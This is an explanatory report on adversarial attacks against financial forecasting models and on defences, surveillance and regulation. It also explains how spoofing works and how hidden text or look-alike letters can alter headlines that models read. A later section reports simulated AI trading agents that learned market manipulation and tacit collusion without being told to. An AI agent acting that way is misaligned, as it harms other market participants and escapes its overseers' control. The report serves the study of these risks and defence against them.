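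Fine-tuning, which briefly trains a finished model on new examples, seems to work better for large general forecasting models. Zhang and colleagues report substantial gains in robustness from simple adversarial fine-tuning, even when the examples came from a different field than the test data. A possible explanation from the theory is that electricity use and road traffic follow strong daily cycles, which a fine-tuned model can still rely on after it learns to ignore small changes, while share prices have few such patterns. Large models also have more room to improve in finance, where *RobustFTS* found two of them, Lag-Llama and TimeGPT, 18 to 21 percentage points more vulnerable than models built for the task.

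### Checking the data first

A detector gives each input a score z and raises an alarm if z exceeds a threshold t. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* sets the threshold through the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = P(z > t, given no attack)

A low threshold stops too many ordinary inputs, and a high one lets larger perturbations through.

Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors on the same pattern they wanted to find, an advantage no real firm would have. One detector, which compares each input with its most similar past examples, failed to find the altered data. The other, a neural network, found more of it but raised many false alarms, and both got worse over the weeks. The researchers suggest that a detector has to know what normal market behaviour looks like, which is the same hard problem the trading model is meant to solve.

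The detector in *RobustFTS* flags an input when models of different types disagree about it. It caught 89.4% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a model that forecasts once a minute would trigger about 20 false alarms in a trading day. If someone altered four of the day's inputs, only about one alarm in six would be real. No person can review the alarms in time, so the system has to respond on its own, probably by not trading. It would then skip about 5% of its trades because of false alarms, and the loss would be larger if those alarms cluster in volatile minutes, when a correct forecast is worth most. An adversary could also set off alarms to keep the firm out of the market.

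Disagreement between models is useful only if the attack misleads some of them and not others. The attack patterns of Nehemya and colleagues transferred between three types of network with almost no loss of effectiveness, so those networks would have agreed on the wrong answer.

Running several models also takes time, because even on separate processors the combined result is ready only when the slowest model finishes. The slowest model that Prata and colleagues timed took 3.9 milliseconds, so a group that included it would miss their one-millisecond guideline for high-frequency trading. Nehemya and colleagues expect some traders to accept the risk of an attack rather than slow their systems down.

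They also suggest the much simpler check of buying the same data from several brokers and discarding records that don't match. The firm then has to pay for every feed and wait for the slowest one. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a price from Chicago needs more than 5 milliseconds to reach New York. A delay of 50 milliseconds hardly matters for a model that looks five minutes ahead, but it uses up a tenth of the time for one that looks half a second ahead. The threshold for a mismatch is also a problem, because a 0.02% change in a $141 share is less than 3 cents, and two untampered feeds can differ by that much if their clocks or delays differ slightly.

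Comparing feeds also does nothing against an adversary who places real orders, because those orders appear in every feed. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of models that read gold prices as images, found a similar limit. Combining two views of the data often helped when an attack altered one view, but attacks on both remained hard to resist.

### Noise and certified bounds

A developer can also add random noise to the training data. This adds no delay, but Baviskar found it consistently weaker than adversarial training. Random noise seldom comes close to the worst case, so it does little to prepare the model for worst-case inputs.

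Noise becomes more useful when the system also adds it at the time of the forecast and averages the results. This method, randomized smoothing, replaces the model f with

g(x) = E[ f(x + z) ]

where z is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, which *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) summarises. For a choice between two answers, if the model gives the same answer on at least a share p of the noisy copies, no perturbation with an overall size (the root of the summed squares) below

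σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable stays below with probability p, for example 1.28 for 90%.

With noise of 2 cents and p at 90%, the limit is 2.6 cents. Spread evenly, that is half a cent on each of 25 prices, or 0.03 cents on each of 6,000. Nehemya and colleagues' pattern for the cheapest group of shares changed prices by an average of 3.6 cents. If it changed all 25 closing prices by that amount, its overall size would be 18 cents, and a guarantee against it would require 14 cents of noise, almost four times the change to each price. Their models' predictions were already unstable under noise as small as the pattern, so with 14 cents of noise the models would probably not give the same prediction 90% of the time.

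The limit is even tighter for order books. In the invented order book, one offer of $5,015 moved the size-weighted average price by 0.57 cents. If the offer stays in the book for the whole minute, it changes all 6,000 inputs, and the overall size of the change is 44 cents. A guarantee that only covers changes up to 2.6 cents doesn't cover even this one offer.

Many forecasting models predict a range of future values with probabilities instead of a single value. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) extends smoothing to these models. It counts a forecast as robust if every input change smaller than a limit η moves the predicted distribution at each future step by less than ε. This movement is the smallest average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The paper also covers the arrival of one new, manipulated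 observation, which should not overturn the forecasts made just before it. A trading system that updates its forecast with each new price faces a similar situation. In the paper's experiments, smoothing improved forecasts under attack.

A simple bound shows how much noise such guarantees need. If all forecasts lie within a range R and the perturbation has an overall size s, the smoothed forecast cannot move by more than

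R · (2Φ(s / 2σ) − 1)

where Φ(a) is the probability that a normal variable is less than a standard deviations above its mean. Suppose a model forecasts price changes between −10 and +10 cents, so R is 20. If the noise is twice as large as the perturbation, the forecast can still move by up to 4 cents. Getting this down to 1 cent takes noise about eight times as large as the perturbation.

The other drawback is delay, because the system has to run the model on many noisy copies of the input for every forecast. If all of 100 copies give the same answer, the firm can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 93%. With 1,000 copies, that lower bound rises to 99.3%. Schaurecker and colleagues' small Apple model takes 0.48 milliseconds per forecast, so running 100 copies one after another would take 48 milliseconds. Running 1,000 would take 0.48 seconds, almost all of the half-second period that its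 shortest forecast covers. Faster hardware could run the copies in parallel, and a system that trades once a minute could wait for them anyway.

A guarantee covers stability, not correctness. A smoothed model can give the same wrong forecast on every noisy copy.

### Searching the repaired model

Retraining moves a model's weak points, and an evaluator who replays the old perturbations may miss the new ones. In the invented table of four snapshots and three orders, the model failed on snapshot A under order 3, on B under order 2, and on D always, which gave a worst-case error of 75%. Suppose that after a repair it fails on A under order 1 and on B under order 3. Replaying the old worst orders gives an error of 25%, and the repair looks complete. A new search finds 75% again. For a repaired model f′ and the old perturbation δ_old, the general rule is

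L(f′(x + δ_old), y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(f′(x + δ), y)

Nehemya and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not adapt the pattern to the defence, but called this unrealistic. They cite Carlini and Wagner (2017), who got past ten published methods of detecting altered inputs by designing new attacks against each.

The new search has to take the repair into account. For an adversarially trained model, the evaluator uses the new parameters, more steps than the training did, several random starts and a search without gradients, in case the training only produced gradient masking. For a model with a detector, the search becomes

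max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to z(x + δ) ≤ t

If the system adds random noise, the evaluator averages the gradient over many noisy copies, because a gradient from one copy points partly in a random direction. If the system compares feeds, the evaluator keeps the changes below the mismatch threshold or switches to real orders.

A search constrained only by the detector can use larger changes than a fixed size limit would allow. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* describes attacks that build up an error inside a model while keeping the values the detector checks small. A model that takes several shares as input also needs tests that change only the shares other than the one being forecast, because *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) describes attacks that distort the forecast of one series by altering related ones.

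Zeng and colleagues found no effective detection or defence in the studies of attacks on price series and payment records that they reviewed. The results above for which the retest is clear fall short of a full informed search, apart from the certified bounds:

| Repair | Delay added to each forecast | How the researchers tested the repaired system |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining by Nehemya and colleagues | None | With the same pattern they had trained on |
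| Detectors by Nehemya and colleagues | One extra model | With the same pattern they had trained on |
| *RobustFTS* | Several models for the detector | Leaves attacks that adapt to the repair to later work |
| Adversarial training by Baviskar | None | Apparently with a new gradient search of ten steps, but no other kind of search |
| *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* | A detector | Assumes an adversary who knows the model, detector and threshold, but trains against a weak gradient search |
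| Smoothing by Yoon and colleagues | Many runs of the model | Needs no search below the certified limit |

The state-space study comes closest to the right threat model, and its adversarial training reduced the error under attack by up to 10%. But gradient-free searches did at least 33% more damage than the small-step gradient search, so training against the gradient search prepares the model for the weaker attack.

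Repairs to single parts of a model also need to be tested again. *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing* (Achar, 2026), a master's project, located the layer where an attack on electricity forecasts took effect and changed that layer's weights. The error on the altered inputs fell by a factor of 96 to 860. The same edit also worked against two other gradient attacks, which Achar takes as a sign that it is not tuned to one attack. However, all three attacks follow the same gradient, so a new search for damaging inputs on the edited model would be much stronger evidence.

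The gains Zhang and colleagues report from fine-tuning would be most convincing if they held up under a search without gradients, because that kind of search damaged one of their original models, TimeMoE, more than the gradient search did.

Developers also retrain models that nobody has attacked, as Byrd and Balch did for every month of their backtest, and even retraining from a new random start can change a model considerably. A robustness result for January's model is little evidence of how robust February's is, so the firm has to repeat the search after every retraining. If a search takes 200 steps on each of 10,000 inputs, and each step takes three times as long as one of Schaurecker and colleagues' forecasts, the search would finish in about 48 minutes on one laptop thread. A firm could run it overnight, before the new model places an order.

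## Preventing manipulation: surveillance, disclosure and required tests

Repairing a model protects one firm, but a manipulator can then target another. Exchanges and regulators can pursue the manipulator or require firms to test their models. A worst-case search can help with both because it finds orders that a manipulator would want to place.

### Spoofing as a hand-made perturbation

Suppose a trader wants 300 shares from the invented order book used earlier, where the best buy price is $9.99 and the best sell price is $10.01. Buying them at once costs $3,004. Instead, the trader offers to buy 300 shares at $9.99 and to sell 2,000 at $10.03, without intending to sell any. This triples the number of shares on sale from 1,000 to 3,000. Some traders conclude that the price is about to fall and sell at $9.99. Once those sales reach the trader's place in the queue, the trader gets the 300 shares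 for $2,997 and cancels the large order. This saves only $7, but a program can repeat the trick thousands of times a day.

In robustness terms, the large sell order is the perturbation, and the main risk to the spoofer is that somebody buys the 2,000 shares. Goldblum and colleagues call spoofers' orders "naive hand-crafted" perturbations. Spoofers choose the price and size of these orders from experience, whereas a search uses the slope of a model's loss to choose them.

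The researchers gave their search a loss to increase and a limit on capital, but no examples of spoofing. In one example, its orders still clustered at the outer prices of the visible book, a pattern the researchers compare to spoofing. The way the size-weighted average is calculated may explain this. In the invented book, adding 500 shares at $10.03 raises the average by 0.57 cents, compared with 0.17 cents at $10.01. The outer order is also safer because buyers have to take 1,000 other shares before they reach it, and spoofers avoid the best prices for the same reason.

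One prepared pattern for making a model forecast a fall consisted of sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Extra sell orders raise the average, so the sequence ends with an artificial rise, and the models probably forecast that this rise would reverse. A human trader who saw the same sell orders might also expect a fall, but the reason would be the apparent supply.

The likeness to spoofing has limits. The researchers judged it from example patterns and did not compare them with the orders of convicted spoofers. Their simulated adversary also never cancels an order.

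Computed patterns can also be much smaller. The spoofer's 2,000 shares in the example above equal everything else in the visible book, while one pattern that Goldblum and colleagues computed took up 0.9% of the book. They warn that optimized patterns may be harder to detect than hand-made ones and could pose a new problem for regulators.

### Training surveillance on computed patterns

Surveillance software at exchanges and brokers looks for signs of manipulation, such as large orders on one side of the book, a small trade on the other, and a quick cancellation. A program needs many labelled examples to learn these signs from data, but spoofing convictions provide few.

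A search can produce as many examples as the evaluator wants:

1. Train several forecasting models on recorded market data.
2. Search for order patterns that mislead them, using different targets, budgets and starting points.
3. Add the patterns to recorded order books and label the results as manipulation.
4. Train a detector to tell these books from unaltered ones.
5. Search again for patterns that mislead the models and also escape the detector, and add them to the training data.

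Without the last step, the detector may only recognise the output of one search method. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, automated a similar contest. One network altered a manipulator's orders to resemble those of an ordinary market maker, while a second was trained to tell the two apart. They then tested in a simulated market whether the altered orders still had a manipulative effect. The altered orders differed considerably from the original strategy, and Wang and Wellman suggest using such variants to train detectors. Because the orders came from simulated traders, the detectors would still need testing on real ones.

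Detectors worked poorly for trading firms in the experiments of Nehemya and colleagues, but a surveillance team has an advantage because it can add up weak evidence before acting. Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulated minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of honest ones. Manipulation is rare, so most single alarms will be false, but the team can count each account's alarms over a month with 1,000 active minutes. An honest account sets off about ten, with a standard deviation of about three. An account that manipulates in 50 of those minutes sets off about 55, which is easy to notice. This assumes that false alarms occur at random. But an honest market maker whose usual orders resemble manipulation would set off an alarm every time, so investigators would still have to look at the orders behind a high count.

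### Comparing records after the market closes

Regulators can also obtain records that identify who placed an order, information that public market data rarely include. In the United States, exchanges and brokers report to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders in shares and options from placement to trade or cancellation.

With order records that identify accounts, a regulator could remove one account's orders from a recorded minute, recompute the model's input and compare the two forecasts. If the forecast is "down" with the orders and "no change" without them, the orders caused the "down" forecast. The regulator could then count how often such changes favoured the account's next trade.

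Suppose an account changed the forecast 200 times in a month, and 120 of the changes favoured its next trade. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of seven. A count of 120 would be unusual for any one honest account, but among 10,000 honest accounts nearly 30 would reach it by luck. A regulator who screens every account therefore needs a stricter threshold, such as 140, which an honest account has less than a one in ten million chance of reaching.

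Trading firms keep their models secret, so the regulator would have to use substitutes, as an attacker does. Weaknesses can transfer between models, which would help the regulator as it helps manipulators. But they transfer unevenly, so an account that does not mislead the substitute may still have misled the real model. The method also keeps other traders' responses to the removed orders in the data, so it measures only those orders' direct effect on the forecast.

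The same approach suits corrupted data feeds. Comparing several brokers' feeds delays a trading firm's orders, but a regulator could later collect each broker's archived records and compare them with the exchange's own. No trade is waiting on the result, so the regulator can take its time and set a strict threshold. Accidental timing errors should push recorded prices up about as often as down, while an adversary who wants to force purchases needs errors that follow a consistent pattern. Over thousands of records, even a change of 0.02% could be detectable.

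Such checks come too late to save the firm that traded on the false data, but they help recover money and deter further attempts. They also leave gaps between markets. For example, the Consolidated Audit Trail does not cover futures, although the 2010 flash crash began in futures and spread to shares within minutes.

### Manipulation that nobody programmed

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to manipulate the market because doing so is profitable. Mizuta (2020), in *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?*, tested this in a simulated market with a genetic algorithm, which generates many trading strategies, keeps the most profitable ones, and combines and varies them to produce the next generation. The algorithm settled on market manipulation as the best strategy, although Mizuta had not instructed it to manipulate. He concludes that regulators may need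 to require developers to prevent this.

The result depends on a market that reacts, because an agent in a backtest gains nothing by misleading anyone. A closed-loop simulation is more realistic, so a learning agent can discover manipulation in it. Firms that train agents in such simulations have to check what the agents learned.

Several learning agents can also discover how to cooperate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which speculators with private information traded through reinforcement learning. The programs earned more than competition would have allowed, "without agreement, communication, or intent". Slides by Goldstein (2026) describe two ways in which this happens:

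- With price-trigger strategies, each program limits its trading as long as the price behaves as expected. If the price moves as though somebody had traded harder, the others respond by trading harder too, which reduces everyone's profit. Each program therefore has a reason to hold back.
- When prices are very noisy, programs abandon aggressive strategies after bad luck and seldom try them again, much like the Q-learning investors in the European Central Bank study. All of them end up trading cautiously, which happens to suit them all.

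Goldstein calls the first "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In either case, the market becomes less liquid and prices carry less information.

Neither mechanism requires misleading anybody, but newer work by the same researchers comes closer to manipulation. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* considers programs that account for how their trades today will change the market tomorrow. The market also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. According to Goldstein's slides, the programs learn to buy aggressively together, which creates a bubble, and then to sell together, which ends it in something like a crash.

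A simplified calculation shows why positive-feedback investors make this profitable. By the feedback formula used earlier, speculators who push the price up by m raise it by m / (1 − g) in total, where g measures how strongly other traders follow. The speculators bought at m/2 above the starting price on average. Selling the shares pushes the price back down by m, so they sell at m/2 below the peak on average. Their profit per share is

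m / (1 − g) − m = m · g / (1 − g)

If m is 10 cents and g is 0.5, the speculators earn 10 cents per share. If nobody follows the price, g is zero and so is the profit. If other traders push the price back, the speculators lose money. The calculation leaves out fees and assumes that the speculators finish selling before the followers do.

It also hides the speculators' need to coordinate. A speculator who sells before the others gets the highest price, and the others then sell into a falling market. The bubble is profitable only if they all wait, and the simulated programs learned to wait.

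Speculators can carry out this kind of manipulation with real trades, so a detector trained to find cancelled orders would miss it. A firm whose model follows trends could instead add such speculators to a closed-loop simulation and measure how much money the model loses to them.

All of this evidence comes from simulated markets. The planning study has only a few informed speculators, which makes cooperation easier to learn than in a market with many changing competitors. It shows that ordinary profit-seeking can lead to manipulation, but provides little evidence of how often that happens on real exchanges.

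### Laws that depend on intent

US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in futures and other derivatives, and describes it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the ban in futures markets, explained in 2013 that recklessness is not enough to violate it. For shares, which Goldblum and colleagues studied, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relies on older, more general provisions against manipulation and fraud.

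The requirement that prosecutors prove intent protects honest traders, who often cancel orders as prices change. In the first criminal trial under the spoofing ban, a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in 2015. On one exchange, other traders had filled about 36% of his small orders and less than 0.1% of his large ones. The programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act like a decoy.

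A learning agent could produce the same fill rates without any such conversation. Its developers would have told it to make money, and its training records would show only that strategies with large cancelled orders earned more. The adversary in Goldblum and colleagues' simulation would be even harder to fit into the definition, because it does not cancel its orders.

Courts often hold companies responsible for what their employees do, but an employee must still have had the intent. The analogy between agents and employees is also losing official support. In July 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It had withdrawn that guidance by October, when it warned that agents do not reason like humans, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

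Lawmakers could judge orders by their effect instead. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (2014) partly takes this approach, since its definition of manipulation includes orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Traders can defend themselves by showing that they had a legitimate reason for the orders and followed accepted market practice.

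It is hard to identify manipulation by an order's effects when models are fragile, because ordinary orders will sometimes mislead them by accident. A rule that punished every misleading order would catch many innocent traders. If firms used more robust models, fewer ordinary orders would mislead them, and the orders that still did would be stronger evidence of manipulation.

Another solution is to require firms to prevent manipulation by testing their agents for it, monitoring the agents' orders and stopping any agent that shows a manipulative pattern. Prosecutors could then prove that a firm skipped the test or ignored a warning, which is easier than proving what a program intended. If a firm kept running an agent after investigators had shown it the pattern, it could hardly claim that the result was an accident.

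### Whether to publish an attack

Manipulators can also learn from research on worst-case inputs. Goldblum and colleagues described their method in detail, and Nehemya and colleagues published their code, so a manipulator who could not have designed a search for such inputs might be able to copy one.

Rizvani and colleagues took a more careful approach in their experiments on altered headlines. They notified the owners of trading platforms of the weakness, proposed countermeasures and shared their code. One alteration replaced letters in a company's name with look-alike letters from another alphabet, and the other added a sentence in web code that browsers do not display. A simple remedy for both is software that converts look-alike letters to the standard ones and deletes hidden text before the model reads the headline, with almost no delay and probably little effect on accuracy.

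As a rough example, suppose a weakness affects 100 firms, and manipulators have a 30% chance of discovering it themselves within a year and attacking every firm that still has it. Without publication, they attack an average of 30 firms. If publication makes the attack certain but leads 80 firms to fix the weakness first, they attack 20. Under these assumptions, publication reduces the average damage whenever the share of firms that stay vulnerable is smaller than the chance that manipulators would have found the weakness anyway. Notifying firms in advance lowers that share before manipulators learn of the weakness.

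The same calculation favours publication less for order-book attacks. No software update removes the weakness, and the repairs described in the previous section often reduce accuracy. If nearly all firms stay vulnerable, publication helps manipulators more than firms, at least in the short run. There is also no obvious owner to notify, because each trading firm builds its own model.

But secrecy also has drawbacks. Spoofers have misled other traders without help from researchers, and a firm that has never seen a computed attack may test its model only with random noise. Outsiders also need the code to judge whether a search for attacks was strong enough.

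Researchers can reduce the conflict by publishing the method and old patterns, and giving exchanges any pattern that still works so they can look for it in their records. Nehemya and colleagues found that prepared patterns weaken over time, so one fitted to data from years ago is of little use to a manipulator. A manipulator could still run the published method on new data, but would have to repeat the work, and exchanges could do the same work and train their detectors on the results.

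Rizvani and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that a dishonest company could mask bad news in its own filings so that analysts' search engines miss it. Researchers who discovered such a weakness would want to notify the search engine providers, not the companies.

### What the rules require firms to test

Existing rules require several kinds of test. Some examine the amount of traffic, others plausible market conditions, and others inputs chosen to cause a failure.

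The US spoofing ban prohibits people from misleading others. It places no duty on a firm whose model is easy to mislead, so it does not require any tests.

The SEC's market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (2010), applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. They must have automatic controls that block orders beyond preset credit or capital limits, orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates, and they must review these controls at least once a year. The SEC enforced the rule against Knight Capital after its 2012 accident. The controls limit the loss from a wrong forecast, whatever its cause, but they do not test how easily the model goes wrong. If a model wrongly buys 1,000 shares at the current price, for example, the order will usually pass every check.

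The European Union's standard for algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires investment firms to test algorithms before using them and to ensure that the algorithms keep working in stressed markets. Once a year, firms must also test whether their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

Such a load test would have caught some real failures, but it doesn't measure robustness to the adversaries studied in this field. The $5,015 order that moves the average price in the invented book is a single message, and a system that processes 80,000 messages a second without error can still act on the wrong forecast. The regulation also requires firms to run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation in their own trading, which could catch an agent that has learned to spoof.

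Banks' rules on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models, come closest to worst-case testing. In guidance issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to test models with extreme inputs and under conditions outside ordinary expectations. They also recommended checking whether small changes to inputs, including changes to several inputs at once, cause unexpectedly large changes in outputs.

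A bank can follow this advice and still miss the worst perturbation. A validator who tests the earlier linear model by changing one of its 6,000 inputs at a time, or all of them at random, will find it extremely stable. The failure shows up only in a search that chooses the changes so that their effects on the output add up.

The Bank of England's principles on model risk took effect in 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The Bank expects these banks to test their models on data from varied conditions and on plausible future scenarios, then have them independently validated. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, wrote in April 2026 that the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. Topics at meetings with banks' chief risk officers in October 2025 included explainability, overfitting (when a model learns quirks of its training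 data), validation and monitoring.

| Rule | Load | Plausible scenarios | Chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban | No | No | No |
| US market-access rule | No, but limits orders | No | No |
| EU standard for algorithmic trading | Yes, at twice the recent peak | Yes, stressed markets | No |
| US model-risk guidance of 2011 | No | Yes, including extreme ones | Partly: small and extreme changes, but no search |
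| UK model-risk principles | No | Yes | No search |

The rules that come closest to requiring a search for worst-case inputs are also written for banks, while many of the fastest models belong to specialised trading firms. A model could therefore trade every hundredth of a second without its owner having to check how small changes to its inputs affect it.

Adding a search to these rules would not take much computing time. The earlier estimate for a small model was 48 minutes on one laptop thread. But a weak search makes a model look robust, so a firm that wants to pass has a reason to search badly. Regulators would have to require evidence of the search's quality or run their own search on the firm's premises.

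A second objection is that if every firm knows the test allows $100,000 of orders, developers will train against that test, and a manipulator can spend $150,000 or choose a different kind of pattern. Identical tests may also lead firms to adopt similar models, which would make it more likely that they fail together. Regulators could address both problems by publishing the method but changing the budget and the searches from year to year, as they vary the scenarios in bank stress tests.

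### The British dispute over stress tests

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, carry out AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI.

Breeden replied on 1 April, and lawmakers published the letter two weeks later, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported. She rejected the description of the Bank's approach but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for understanding AI. The Bank's plans have three parts:

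| Work described in the letter | What it examines | Whether it searches for a model's worst input |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Effects of AI investment and adoption on the economy and markets | No |
| Cyber and operational tests | Whether firms can withstand disruption, including attackers who use AI | No |
| Simulations with other central banks | Whether trading agents herd | Possibly, if an adversary takes part |

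The scenario analysis covers risks such as a sharp fall in AI companies' share prices, which could hurt even banks that use no AI. The cyber tests build on two "severe-but-plausible" attack scenarios from an industry taskforce, but an adversary could use an attack that seems implausible.

The simulation project comes closest to the committee's request because it concerns how AI behaves in markets. But the central banks build the agents themselves, so the results will describe a type of agent, not any firm's system. The letter includes no commitment to make trading firms find the worst input for their own models. The committee's recommendation did not specify such a test either, so both sides could say that stress tests were under way and mean different things.

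In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told the Treasury Committee that AI in financial markets posed no systemic risk at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said the Bank would first raise any concerns with the firms involved. By June 2026, Breeden thought the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic for a person to review everything an agent does, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

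In October, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said that firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure, and confirmed that the rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. The same month, the FCA's chief executive told the Treasury Committee that it was not asking for new powers over AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports both statements but does not describe a method for the stress tests, and a firm could reasonably take "stress-test" to mean a load test.

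Reports of near misses could help prevent manipulation. If several firms report that their models nearly traded on the same strange pattern of orders, a regulator can look up who placed the orders, whereas one firm alone would see only a minute of unusual data.

A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October gives some idea of how many firms such rules would affect. Of the 105 firms that answered all the questions, 80% used agents to support decisions that people control, 46% used agents that can act within set limits, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, used agents with broad autonomy. These figures describe only the firms that replied, and an agent that acts within limits may be paying invoices instead of trading shares.

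The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, sets out the Financial Policy Committee's latest position. The committee considers that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. Business Quarter reports that the committee still regards the use of agents in the most important financial functions as limited. The committee wants safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give their agents, and considers it unsettled who is liable when an automated transaction goes wrong. It also accepts that agents could collectively cause harm even when each one works as its owner intended.

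A rule that asks firms only to test their own models therefore leaves a gap, because only an authority with access to several firms could test whether their models fail together. Markets also cross borders, and a British regulator cannot inspect a model in Chicago that trades the same assets. On the day the report appeared, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing new AI models before and after release, as Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.
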